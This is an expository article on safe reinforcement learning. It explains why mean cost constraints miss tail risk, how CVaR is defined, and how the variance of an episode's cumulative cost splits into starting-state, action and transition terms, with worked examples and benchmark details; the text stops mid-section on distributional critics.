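# How random environments and random policies spread cumulative cost in safe reinforcement learning

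## Cumulative cost as a random quantity

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward, a number that scores progress on the task. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the dynamics are the rule by which the environment moves to its next state after an action. Either rule may involve chance. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability and draws one, while a deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state. An episode is one complete run, from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it.

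In safe reinforcement learning, each step carries a cost as well as a reward. The cost is zero when nothing unsafe happens and positive when something does. The designer sets a limit on the cost and leaves the reward unchanged. A designer could instead subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, but would then have to decide in advance how much task progress one collision is worth. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) credits Ray, Achiam and Amodei with the 2019 proposal to keep the two signals separate and make constrained optimisation the main formalism of the field.

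### The constrained problem

The standard model for safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which its publisher, Routledge, describes as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low while raising throughput. A CMDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, dynamics, a reward function, a cost function, a time limit and a budget $d$.

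*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) applies the model to Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks. In the navigation tasks, the cost at each step is the number of safety violations in progress. In the speed-limited locomotion tasks, the cost is one at every step where the robot exceeds the limit and zero otherwise. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, so a running robot may speed for 25 steps in an episode. The budget does not limit the cost of any single step.

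Write $r_t$ and $c_t$ for the reward and cost at step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps. The undiscounted return $R$ and the undiscounted cost-return $C$ are

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t, \qquad C = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t ,$$

and the CMDP objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d .$$

In words: among all policies $\pi$ whose average cost-return is at most $d$, find the one with the highest average return.

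Many papers replace these sums with discounted ones, which multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ a little below one. The practical reason, according to Yang and colleagues, is that the agent can then learn a single estimate of future cost for each state instead of a separate one for each time step. But the discounted sum is a different quantity. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 300 counts about a twentieth as much as one at the start, so the budget has to be converted to match. Tetteh and Fleming train with discounted targets but evaluate on undiscounted totals, which are what an operator would count.

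### What the mean leaves out

The constraint applies to the expectation of $C$, which is a random variable. Running the same trained policy a hundred times will usually produce a range of totals, since the starting state, the actions and the next states can all differ between runs.

Tetteh and Fleming illustrate how much the average can omit with a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost-return is 10, well within a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten reaches four times the budget. A policy that incurred a cost of exactly 10 in every episode would have the same mean and never exceed the budget, but the CMDP objective treats the two as equally safe. If the erratic policy earned slightly more reward, the objective would favour it. Yang and colleagues' main complaint against expectation-based methods is that, between two policies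 that both meet the constraint, they favour the one with higher return however widely its costs vary.

Costs are never negative, so the worst tenth of episodes can account for at most all of the total cost, and their average is at most ten times the mean. A policy that just meets a mean budget of 25 could therefore average 250 over its worst tenth. The 90-and-10 policy reaches this limit because all of its cost falls in the worst tenth of its episodes.

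### Quantiles, value at risk and CVaR

To constrain bad episodes one needs a number that describes them. Let $F(z)$ be the probability that an episode's cost-return is $z$ or less. The $p$-quantile is the smallest cost at which that probability reaches $p$:

$$F^{-1}(p) = \inf\{z : F(z) \ge p\}.$$

Value at risk at level $\alpha$ is the quantile at $1-\alpha$, a cost that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes exceed. It does not depend on how far those episodes exceed it. In the 90-and-10 example, the value at risk at level 0.1 is zero because 90 percent of episodes cost nothing, and it would still be zero if the other ten episodes cost a million each.

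Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages over the tail instead of marking where it begins:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du .$$

This is the average cost-return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. With 100 recorded episodes and $\alpha = 0.1$, Tetteh and Fleming sort the totals and average the ten largest. For the 90-and-10 policy, this average is 100, while the mean over all episodes is 10. A smaller $\alpha$ is stricter, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the mean.

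CVaR comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, developed it for choosing portfolios and list its other names, among them mean shortfall and tail VaR. They note that a portfolio with low CVaR always has low value at risk, but the example above shows that one with low value at risk can still have high CVaR.

Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe when its CVaR at level 0.1 is within the same budget $d$ that the mean constraint uses. Tail safety implies that the mean is within budget, since the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is at least the average over all episodes. Individual episodes can still exceed the budget. For example, suppose $d = 25$ and, out of 100 episodes, nine of the worst ten cost 20 and the other costs 70. The worst ten then average 25, so the policy is tail-safe.

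A shortcut in the definition of CVaR can mislead anyone who compares papers. Yang and colleagues write CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at or above the value at risk, $\mathbb{E}[C \mid C \ge F^{-1}(1-\alpha)]$. This agrees with the integral for a smooth distribution, but not for the 90-and-10 policy. There the value at risk is zero and every episode costs at least zero, so the formula returns the plain mean, 10. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to the discrete distributions that come from finite samples. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) gives the general rule that CVaR is a weighted average of the value at risk and the losses beyond it. If only five episodes in a hundred cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, the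 worst tenth is half zeros and half hundreds, so the CVaR at level 0.1 is 50. The shortcut would give 5. This matters in safe reinforcement learning because episode costs are often counts of violations, with many exact zeros.

The meaning of $\alpha$ also varies between sources. The online notebook *stochastic risk measures* follows a common convention in finance, in which $\alpha = 0.9$ refers to the worst 10 percent of outcomes. If $\alpha$ is instead the share of episodes in the tail, 0.9 refers to the worst 90 percent, which is hardly stricter than the mean. For the 90-and-10 policy, "CVaR at 0.9" is 100 under the first convention and about 11 under the second. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) uses $\alpha$ as the tail share but writes its formula for rewards, where the bad tail is the lower one.

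CVaR also depends on which distribution the tail is taken from. Tetteh and Fleming use the distribution over complete episodes, with all starting states pooled. Zhang and Weng compute a CVaR separately for each starting state and then average the results. They defend this as more cautious than averaging the random totals first, but it is less cautious than pooling. Suppose the ten expensive episodes in the example all come from one starting layout in ten, and this layout always leads to a cost of 100. Each layout then has no spread of its own, so the average of the separate CVaRs is 10, while the pooled CVaR is still 100. Yang and colleagues instead limit the CVaR of discounted future cost at every state and action along the way. A policy can satisfy one of these constraints and violate another.

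### Chance and ignorance

The spread in cost-return that remains when the environment and policy are perfectly known is an instance of aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão et al., 2023) gives the example of a car that does not reach exactly the same speed each time the same force is applied, because of small effects that nobody can track. This uncertainty is aleatoric. If the car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, the resulting uncertainty about its acceleration is epistemic, and weighing the car more accurately would reduce it. The two kinds can also mix, as when transitions are random and their probabilities are known only roughly. *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester et al., 2004) ties each kind to an experiment. Internal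 variance is the variation in totals when a fully known system is restarted many times from the same state. Parametric variance is the variation in estimated averages when the system is re-estimated from many fresh batches of data. In the paper's application, a mail-order firm with about 1.72 million customers, the internal variance averaged out and only the parametric variance mattered. Internal variance still matters to the operator of a single robot, who has to deal with the outcome of each episode.

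Badings and colleagues describe aleatoric uncertainty as intrinsic to the environment. In work on cost distributions the term has a wider reach, because the policy may roll dice as well. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, attribute the randomness in long-term cost to the stochastic policy and the dynamics together, and their 2022 paper speaks of a cost distribution that the aleatoric uncertainty of both induces. The mathematics supports this usage. Once the policy is fixed, the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

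$$P^\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a),$$

and the policy's probabilities $\pi$ and the environment's probabilities $P$ have merged into one random process. Someone who saw only the sequence of states could not, in general, say which source had produced a given surprise.

The 2021 paper gives an example in which each action has a certain outcome, so all the randomness comes from the policy. An agent makes two decisions. Each time it can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, for neither. The budget is 1.95, and the policy moves with probability 0.9 at each decision. The expected cost-return is 1.8, which is within the budget, but the agent moves twice with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and then incurs a cost of 2. The policy therefore exceeds its budget in about four episodes out of five, though only by 0.05. This example shows how often violations can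 happen, while the 90-and-10 policy shows how large they can be. It also shows a difference between the two sources of randomness that is not visible in the merged formula. More data will not remove either source, but a designer can remove the policy's randomness by choosing a deterministic policy and cannot do the same for the environment's.

### How the idea developed

The study of whole distributions of totals is much older than safe reinforcement learning, and for most of that time it concerned rewards. Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, gave a formula for the variance of the discounted return under a fixed deterministic policy, so that all the spread came from the transitions. If $v(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$, $V(s)$ its variance and $\beta$ the discount factor, the formula amounts to

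$$V(s) = \mathrm{Var}\big[\,r + \beta v(s')\,\big] + \beta^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

The first term is the uncertainty about where the next step leads, and the second is the discounted uncertainty after that. In Sobel's numerical example, an agent can take a certain discounted return of 3 or a gamble with a mean of 3.33 and a variance of about 13.9. Maximising the expectation selects the gamble. Sobel also found that variance is hard to optimise. Two plans can each have zero variance from every state but different variances once the same random first step is added to both, because that step may lead to states whose average returns lie further apart under one plan than under the other. The usual method of improving a policy one decision at a time relies on this not happening.

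Variance also gives an unusually good episode the same weight as an unusually bad one. In *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2012, originally 2010), Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues set out to estimate the full probability density of the discounted return, with randomness from transitions, rewards and the policy. They derived a recursive equation for the density, but it was too unwieldy to solve in general, so they approximated the density with Gaussian and Laplace distributions. Any statistic of the return can be computed from the fitted density, and they used a quantile to choose actions.

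These were tools for people who already cared about risk. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the distribution deserves a central place even when the goal is simply a high average, and backed the claim with strong scores on Atari video games. Their approach, distributional reinforcement learning, rests on an equation that carries over directly to costs:

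$$C(s,a) \overset{D}{=} c(s,a) + \gamma\, C(S', A').$$

The discounted cost-return from a state and action has the same distribution as the immediate cost plus the discounted cost-return from the random next state $S'$ and random next action $A'$. The sign $\overset{D}{=}$ means equality of distributions, not of individual outcomes. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) represents the distribution by a set of learned quantiles, which suits a tail measure well. The general overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers return distributions, and notes that two actions can have the same expected return and very different risk profiles.

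The term "value distribution" has two meanings in this literature. Bellemare and colleagues use it for the distribution of the random return, and stress that it describes randomness in the agent's interaction with the environment, not uncertainty about the environment itself. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses it for a distribution over average returns that comes from not knowing the true dynamics.

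Researchers extended distributional methods from rewards to safety costs in 2021. With only a reward, the bad tail of the return mixes harmful episodes with those in which the agent merely did poorly. Yang and colleagues gave the cost its own distributional critic, a learned model of the whole distribution of future cost from a state and action, and constrained the CVaR it predicts. In the same year, Zhang and Weng allowed constraints on almost any smooth function of the cost distribution, including its variance, its CVaR and the probability of reaching a bad state, and required safety both during and after training.

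Reporting habits changed more slowly than methods. Tetteh and Fleming observe that evaluations on Safety-Gymnasium commonly report average episode cost, and that the benchmark tables show mean cost even for a 2026 algorithm whose training responds to the CVaR of episode costs.

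## Where the spread comes from: starting state, dynamics and policy

Even when a trained policy is held fixed, chance affects the cumulative cost of an episode at several points. The environment first samples a starting state, which in a navigation task sets the positions of the robot, the goal and the hazards. At each step, a stochastic policy then samples an action, and the environment samples the next state from its dynamics. If the cost signal is noisy, for example because a contact sensor sometimes misses a collision, the cost recorded at each step is also random.

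Some noise in physical robots does not fit this list neatly. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, count imperfect actuators and sensors among the reasons one policy earns different returns from run to run. Actuator noise alters the movement after the policy has chosen it, so it belongs to the dynamics, even if it looks like a random action. Sensor noise is harder to place because it can make even a deterministic policy act differently on two visits to the same physical state. The action is then random given that state, but the designer cannot remove this randomness by choosing a deterministic policy.

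### Splitting the cost of one episode

A running forecast of the episode's total cost shows exactly how much each random draw contributes to the spread. Let $V_t(s)$ be the expected undiscounted cost from step $t$ to the end of the episode when the agent is in state $s$ and follows its policy. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the same expectation when the agent takes action $a$ at step $t$ and follows its policy afterwards. Both depend on $t$ because less time remains later in the episode. Before the episode begins, the forecast is the overall mean $\mathbb{E}[C]$. Once the starting state $s_0$ is drawn, the forecast becomes $V_0(s_0)$.

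Each action then changes the forecast by its cost advantage,

$$A_t = Q_t(s_t,a_t) - V_t(s_t),$$

which is positive when the action is more expensive than the policy's average choice in that state. The environment's response changes the forecast again, by

$$B_t = c_t + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - Q_t(s_t,a_t),$$

which is positive when the step turns out worse than one would have expected from the action. Adding the two cancels $Q_t$ and leaves $c_t + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - V_t(s_t)$. Over a whole episode the $V$ terms cancel too, each against its neighbour at the next step, and $V_T$ is zero because no cost follows the last step. What remains is

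$$C = \mathbb{E}[C] + \underbrace{\big(V_0(s_0) - \mathbb{E}[C]\big)}_{\text{starting state}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A_t}_{\text{actions}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} B_t}_{\text{transitions}} .$$

The equation holds exactly in every single episode, not only on average.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024) derived this kind of split for rewards in *Skill or Luck?*. In their opening example, two people pick their own lottery numbers and one wins. Both had the same expected winnings, so the winner's choice of numbers earns no credit for the prize. They call the action terms skill and the transition terms luck, and treat the environment as a second, imaginary player whose moves are the next states. "Skill" fits less well here because, once the policy is fixed, the action it samples is as much a matter of chance as the robot's next state.

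Their version is discounted, so the action term at step $t$ carries a factor $\gamma^t$ and the transition term $\gamma^{t+1}$. It also uses the expected reward of each state and action, which leaves only the next state to luck. Safety costs often depend on where the agent ends up, and Tetteh and Fleming define them that way. The transition term above therefore has two parts. With $\bar c(s,a)$ for the expected cost of a single step,

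$$B_t = \big[c_t - \bar c(s_t,a_t)\big] + \big[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(S') \mid s_t,a_t]\big].$$

The first bracket is the surprise in the immediate cost, and the second is the surprise in future costs. A robot that skids into a wall tends to get both at once. When this happens, the two brackets are correlated, so it is safer to keep them together.

### Why the variances add

Given everything that has happened up to state $s_t$, the action term averages zero, since $V_t$ is the average of $Q_t$ over the policy's choices. Given everything up to and including the action, the transition term averages zero as well. So whatever value an earlier term took, any later term still averages zero, and so does the product of the two. The terms are uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances:

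$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = \mathrm{Var}\big(V_0(s_0)\big) + \sum_t \mathbb{E}[A_t^2] + \sum_t \mathbb{E}[B_t^2].$$

We can check this against two earlier examples. The agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each of two decisions has no starting or transition terms. Its action term at each decision is $+0.1$ with probability 0.9 and $-0.9$ with probability 0.1, so the variance is 0.09 per decision and 0.18 in total. The policy whose ten expensive episodes in a hundred all come from one starting layout has only a starting term, with a variance of 900.

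Although the terms are uncorrelated, the action affects how large the next transition term can be. A skid adds little cost when a robot is in the middle of an empty floor, but it can add a lot when the robot is brushing past a row of vases. The transition part of the variance therefore depends on the policy too, and retraining the policy changes it. Flageat and colleagues call an environment heteroscedastic when the spread of outcomes depends on the policy. Their example of the opposite case is a sensor that adds constant white noise to the reward, which gives every policy the same spread. The same noise on a cost would add equally to every policy's variance over episodes of equal length, and training would not reduce that added variance.

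A deterministic policy has action terms of zero. Switching from a stochastic policy to a deterministic one also changes which states the agent visits and the cumulative cost it can expect from them, so the starting and transition terms change as well.

### A slippery corridor

A robot always starts in the same state and makes one decision, which route to take to the other end of a building. Its policy chooses a shortcut or a detour, each with probability 1/2. On the shortcut, the robot slips with probability 0.2 and incurs a cost of 100; otherwise it incurs no cost. The detour always has a cost of 10.

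The expected cost is 20 on the shortcut and 10 on the detour. The policy takes each route half the time, so the overall expected cost is 15. Choosing the shortcut raises the expected cost by 5, and choosing the detour lowers it by 5. On the shortcut, the floor then raises it by 80 or lowers it by 20.

| Episode | Probability | Mean | Action term | Transition term | Cost-return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
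| Shortcut, slip | 0.1 | 15 | +5 | +80 | 100 |
| Shortcut, no slip | 0.4 | 15 | +5 | −20 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.5 | 15 | −5 | 0 | 10 |

The action term is always 5 in size, so its variance is 25. The transition term has a variance of 1,600 on the shortcut and none on the detour, which averages to 800. These add up to 825, the full variance of the cost-return. By this decomposition, the policy's coin toss accounts for 3 percent of the variance and the floor for the other 97.

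Now suppose that the floor was already wet or dry before the robot set out. It is wet with probability 0.2, the robot cannot tell, and it slips if it takes the shortcut on a wet floor. The robot behaves as before and the three cost-returns have the same probabilities, so nothing observable has changed. But we can now reveal the state of the floor first and the robot's choice second. The expected cost is 55 on a wet floor, halfway between 100 and 10, and 5 on a dry floor. The variance of this first revision is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 50^2 = 400$, and the remaining 425 comes from the robot's choice once the floor is known. The environment's share of the variance has dropped from 97 percent to 48 percent.

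Both calculations are correct. They differ because the effect of the floor depends on the action. A wet floor raises the cost of the shortcut but not of the detour. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size can be calculated separately. Relative to the mean cost of 15, the shortcut adds 5 on average and the detour subtracts 5, while a wet floor adds 40 on average and a dry one subtracts 10. If these effects simply added up, the shortcut's cost would be 60 on a wet floor and 10 on a dry one, but the actual costs are 100 and 0. The detour's cost would be 50 on a wet floor and 0 on a dry one, but it is 10 on both. Subtracting the predicted costs from the actual ones leaves $+40$, $-10$, $-40$ and $+10$, which have a variance of 400 when weighted by their probabilities.

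Of the 825, 25 comes from the action alone, 400 from the floor alone and 400 from their interaction. A sequential split assigns the interaction to whichever source is revealed second. In the step-by-step split, the action always comes before the transition, so the interaction goes to the dynamics. This order matches the order of events, which is a good reason to use it, but it doesn't show that the floor causes 97 percent of the spread. Any such percentage needs to be reported with which source came first.

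### Variance shares and the tail

It would be convenient if these percentages also applied to the bad episodes. They do not. In the corridor, the worst tenth of episodes are exactly the slips, so the CVaR at level 0.1 is 100. The action accounts for only 3 percent of the variance in the step-by-step split, yet a robot that always took the detour would have a CVaR of 10. One that always took the shortcut would still have a CVaR of 100. Drying the floor, with the coin toss left in place, would also bring the CVaR down to 10. Either change alone removes the whole excess over 10, so there is no way to divide that excess into a part that the policy could save and a part that the floor could save. (Which probability for the shortcut is best is a separate question, and depends on what one is trying to minimise.)

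Even when sources of spread do not interact, the source that contributes most to the variance can differ from the one that contributes most to the tail. Suppose that half of all starting layouts cost 60 and the other half nothing, and that a motor fault, which occurs in one episode in a hundred regardless of the layout, adds 200. The layouts have a variance of 900 and the fault a variance of 396, so the layouts account for 69 percent of the total. But the worst hundredth of episodes all have a fault. Their average cost is 230, against an overall mean of 32, and the fault accounts for all of the difference because high-cost layouts are no more common among these episodes than elsewhere. In the worst tenth, whose average is 77, the layouts account for 27 of the excess of 45 and the fault for 18. Each source's share of the excess therefore depends on how far into the tail one looks, which a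 single variance share does not show.

The calculation behind these last figures works generally because the cost of each episode is an exact sum of terms. Averaging each term over the worst episodes gives terms that add up exactly to the CVaR. For the corridor, the sum is $15 + 5 + 80 = 100$. This breakdown describes the tail better than a variance share does, but it still depends on the order of revelation. With the floor revealed first, the sum becomes $15 + 40 + 45$. The breakdown also applies only to the existing policy and does not predict how the tail would change under a different one.

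### Measuring the split

We know every expectation in the corridor, but in a real task we don't know $V_t$ and $Q_t$, so we have to estimate them or use a method that doesn't need them.

Pan and Schölkopf estimate these terms by fitting three functions to recorded episodes, one for each kind of term. The functions must sum to the observed return, and the action and transition terms must average zero in the way described above. They prove that the exact functions are the only solution if the recorded behaviour has some chance of producing every possible transition. The condition on the action terms is easy to impose because the policy's probabilities are known. The condition on the transition terms is harder because it requires an average over all possible next states, whose probabilities are unknown. They therefore train a second model to compress each transition into one of a limited number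 of codes, which makes the average practical to compute. The method is designed to learn better policies from old data. Using it to attribute spread would require allowing for errors in the fitted functions, which can move variance from one source to another without changing the total.

In a simulator, the two sources of spread can be separated more directly by fixing the environment's random numbers with a seed, running the policy several times with fresh action sampling, and repeating this with other seeds. Differences in cumulative cost between runs with the same seed come from the policy's sampling, since the environment's random numbers are the same. Differences between the seeds' average costs come from the environment, apart from some noise because each average covers only a few runs.

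In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) used such a table to study a language model with about two billion parameters that acts as an office assistant. The model uses thirteen tools to work in a simulated office with customers, orders, stock and support tickets. Tool calls have a fault rate of 0.25. A faulty call may fail once, hit a rate limit, fail for the rest of the episode, return out-of-date information or return a truncated list. About three quarters of episodes contain at least one fault. The reward depends on whether the records are correct at the end.

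For each of 16 test tasks, Sakib drew 8 fault schedules and ran the model 8 times on each. If $\mathrm{MS}_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance inside a row and $\mathrm{MS}_{\text{between}}$ is 8 times the variance of the row averages, then the environment's variance is estimated as

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{env}} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\mathrm{MS}_{\text{between}} - \mathrm{MS}_{\text{within}}}{8}\right).$$

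The subtraction corrects for the residual noise in the row averages. The "luck share" is this estimate divided by the sum of the estimate and $\mathrm{MS}_{\text{within}}$. Because the estimate cannot fall below zero, the share is about 0.03 even when the schedule has no effect.

This measurement reveals the environment first, so the interaction is counted on the policy's side. Sakib warns that this side is "not pure skill", since the same fault can be harmless or fatal depending on what the model does next. By this method, the corridor's luck share would be 0.48, not 0.97. One could measure the interaction itself by also reusing the policy's random numbers across schedules, so that the table had meaningful columns. However, two episodes soon diverge, and after that the same random number selects among different actions in a different situation.

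The environment's random numbers have the same problem. If the fifth call were scheduled to fail, a model that made one extra call early on would meet the fault at a different point in the task. Sakib instead ties each draw to an event, identified by the tool, the record it acts on and how many times that combination has already occurred. Two runs that reach the same request by different routes then get the same draw. In the corridor, this is equivalent to deciding whether the floor is wet even in episodes where the robot takes the detour.

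Before training with tool faults, the luck share in the six runs was between 0.33 and 0.38. After 100 training steps, it was between 0.44 and 0.53. It also rose in the eight other runs, which took the same test but trained without tool faults, and the highest final value, 0.63, came from a model trained in a fault-free office. In Sakib's figures for one of the six runs, the variance of the difference between two attempts under the same schedule fell from 0.223 to 0.148, while under different schedules it barely changed, from 0.338 to 0.327. The model had become more consistent, but its success depended more on which faults it met, so the environment's part of the variance grew in absolute terms as well as in share.

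The numbers are weak evidence about other environments. In the first version of the office, the luck share was only 0.03, no more than the method reports when there is none. Sakib, who had predicted at least 0.15, then fixed several defects, added a new type of fault and settled on a mixture calibrated to give a noticeable share. The study also measures reward, not cost, and holds each task fixed, so it leaves out variation between tasks, the counterpart of variation in the starting state. The luck share would not show whether a cumulative cost has a long tail, which a final grade of success or failure cannot have.

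Flageat and colleagues switched on one kind of noise at a time in two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah. They ran each final policy 256 times and measured the spread of its return by the median absolute deviation, the distance from the median within which half of the runs fall. For policies trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, the deviation on Ant was 1.7 with random starting states, 56 with observation noise and 119 with action noise. On HalfCheetah, it was 151 with random starting states, 280 with observation noise and 210 with action noise. How much the starting state matters therefore depends on the robot.

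Each policy was trained under the noise it was tested with, so differences between these figures reflect what the policies learned as well as the direct effect of the noise. The figures therefore do not show how much each source contributes to the spread of a single policy. The median absolute deviation is also a poor measure for safety, because outliers hardly affect it. Flageat and colleagues chose it for that reason, but outliers are the main concern in safe reinforcement learning. The 90-and-10 policy from the previous section, for example, has a median absolute deviation of zero.

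### Hidden state that looks like chance

Whether the floor was wet was settled before the robot moved, and it counted as chance only because the robot could not see it. If the robot gets a sensor that detects water but still chooses its route by the same coin toss, the step-by-step split changes. The state of the floor is now part of the starting state, so the starting term has a variance of 400. The action terms have a variance of 425, because choosing the shortcut raises the expected cost greatly on a wet floor and lowers it slightly on a dry one. The transition terms are zero. The dynamics' share of the variance has therefore fallen from 97 percent to zero, although no episode's cost has changed. These figures are the same as when the floor came first, because the split depends on what is known at each point.

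This differs in practice from a floor where slipping is truly random, because a robot that can see water can take the shortcut when the floor is dry and the detour when it is wet. Its mean cost is then 2 and its worst cost is 10. Without a water sensor, its best protection against slips is to take the detour every time. Flageat and colleagues point out that real applications are never fully observable, and give wear and tear, miscalibration and a user's mental state as examples of hidden factors. To the agent, these all appear as randomness in the dynamics or the observations. Adding a sensor may therefore reduce some of the spread in cost that seems irreducible.

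An agent can sometimes recover part of the hidden state from memory. For example, a robot that has just skidded has learned something about the floor ahead. The variances add only if each forecast uses everything revealed by the earlier terms. A cost model that uses only the current observation leaves out the skid, so its later errors can be predictable from its earlier ones. The sum over the episode is still exact, but the terms may be correlated, so their variances need not add.

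### What is random in Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym is the older of the two main benchmark suites, and Safety-Gymnasium keeps its navigation tasks. In both, a robot moves around a flat area and must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding various objects. The main random element is the layout. Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that Safety Gym draws a new one at the start of every episode, from a continuous and minimally restricted distribution, so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. The documentation page for Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* tasks lists eight hazards and one vase at level 1, and ten of each at level 2. According to its programming reference, Safety-Gymnasium saves a record of the layout after each reset.

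The environment adds little randomness within an episode. When the robot reaches a goal, Safety Gym draws a new goal position and leaves everything else where it is. In the button task, it highlights a new button. The gremlins, moving objects that the robot must not touch, each travel around a circle whose position comes from the layout. The physics engine draws no random numbers by default. Safety Gym has settings for noisy actuators and for a random number of physics steps per action, but both are off by default.

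| Draw in Safety Gym | When it happens | Term it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Positions and headings of robot and objects | Start of the episode | Starting state |
| Next goal position or next button | After each success | Transition |
| Actuator noise, random number of physics steps | Never, by default | Transition, if switched on |
| Action | Every step, if the policy is stochastic | Action |

The cost adds no randomness of its own. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, it is one at any step with an unsafe interaction and zero otherwise, so the undiscounted cost-return is the number of unsafe steps.

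For a deterministic policy, the initial layout determines the entire cost up to the first success, and the only new randomness after that is where each new goal appears. The robot, however, observes only part of the layout. Its main sensor is a simulated lidar that divides the surroundings into sectors and, for each kind of object, reports only the nearest one in each sector. The robot cannot see a second hazard behind the first, or tell from a single reading which way a gremlin is heading. Much of what surprises it during an episode was therefore already fixed at the start. In one sense even the later goal positions were, since the episode's seed determines the random numbers used to generate them.

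These details affect how to read published tail measurements. Tetteh and Fleming evaluate each policy with the mean of its action distribution instead of a sample from it, so the costs they report contain no action terms, and the spread in their navigation results comes from layouts and later goals. Algorithms of this type normally do sample their actions during training, which adds a source of spread to the cost-returns they learn from that is absent in evaluation. The evaluation seeds run in a fixed sequence from one episode to the next, so every policy for a given task faces the same 100 starting layouts, which makes policies easier to compare. But one episode per seed gives only a single column of the table, which is not enough to separate the effect of the layout from that of the goals drawn later.

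Tetteh and Fleming also plot how cost accumulates over 40 episodes for one policy per task. In the navigation tasks, violations in the four highest-cost episodes occur over long stretches of the run. The robot seems to keep crossing the same hazards, or to have become stuck in one, rather than making a single slip in a corridor.

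## Learning the distribution of future cost

Running a finished policy many times shows how widely its cost varies. This is too slow during training, because the policy keeps changing and the algorithm has to compare actions in individual states. In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) judged that sampling whole futures at every update would take too much computation, so they used a neural network as a distributional critic. A second network, the actor, represents the policy and learns from the critic's output.

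### The distributional Bellman equation

The critic can learn from single steps because the discounted cost-return of a fixed policy $\pi$ obeys the recursion given earlier. With its random draws written out, that recursion is

$$C(s,a) \overset{D}{=} c(s,a) + \gamma\, C(S',A'), \qquad S' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a),\quad A' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid S').$$

Sampling from the right-hand side, called the target, means drawing a next state from the dynamics, then a next action from the policy, then a value from the distribution of future cost for that state and action. The last draw accounts for all later chance events. The target includes randomness from both the dynamics and the policy, and there is no need to separate the two.

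The slippery corridor from the previous section shows this if we add a first step, in which the robot leaves its dock at no cost, and ignore discounting. We build the target for the dock by tossing the policy's coin to choose the next action. The shortcut costs 100 with probability 0.2 and zero otherwise, while the detour always costs 10. The dock's distribution is therefore 100 with probability 0.1, 10 with probability 0.5 and zero with probability 0.4, which reflects the randomness of both the coin toss and the slip.

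One step later, when the robot chooses its route, the critic has one output for the shortcut and another for the detour. Neither output includes the randomness of the coin toss, because the current action is an input to the critic. Separate outputs are useful for training the actor, which requires comparing actions, but they measure the policy's own risk poorly. At level 0.1, the CVaR is 100 for the shortcut and 10 for the detour. Their average under the coin toss is 55, whereas the CVaR of the robot's actual episodes is 100. As with starting states, the average of separate CVaRs is never higher than the CVaR of the pooled outcomes.

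The recursion also explains why learning can succeed from a bad initial guess. The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two distributions are by matching them quantile by quantile and averaging the gaps (or a power of the gaps). *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) relies on a result of Bellemare and colleagues that replacing every distribution by its target multiplies the largest Wasserstein distance from the true distributions by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that distance at least halves in about 69 rounds. The result assumes a fixed policy and exact distributions, but in practice the policy keeps changing and a neural network can only approximate the distributions.

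### The Gaussian critic

The simplest distributional critic outputs only a mean and a variance. Tang and colleagues developed it for rewards in simulated driving, and Yang and colleagues applied it to costs in Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC). Write $Q(s,a)$ for the mean discounted future cost, $\sigma^2(s,a)$ for its variance, and $Q'$ and $\sigma'^2$ for the same quantities at the random next state and action. Then

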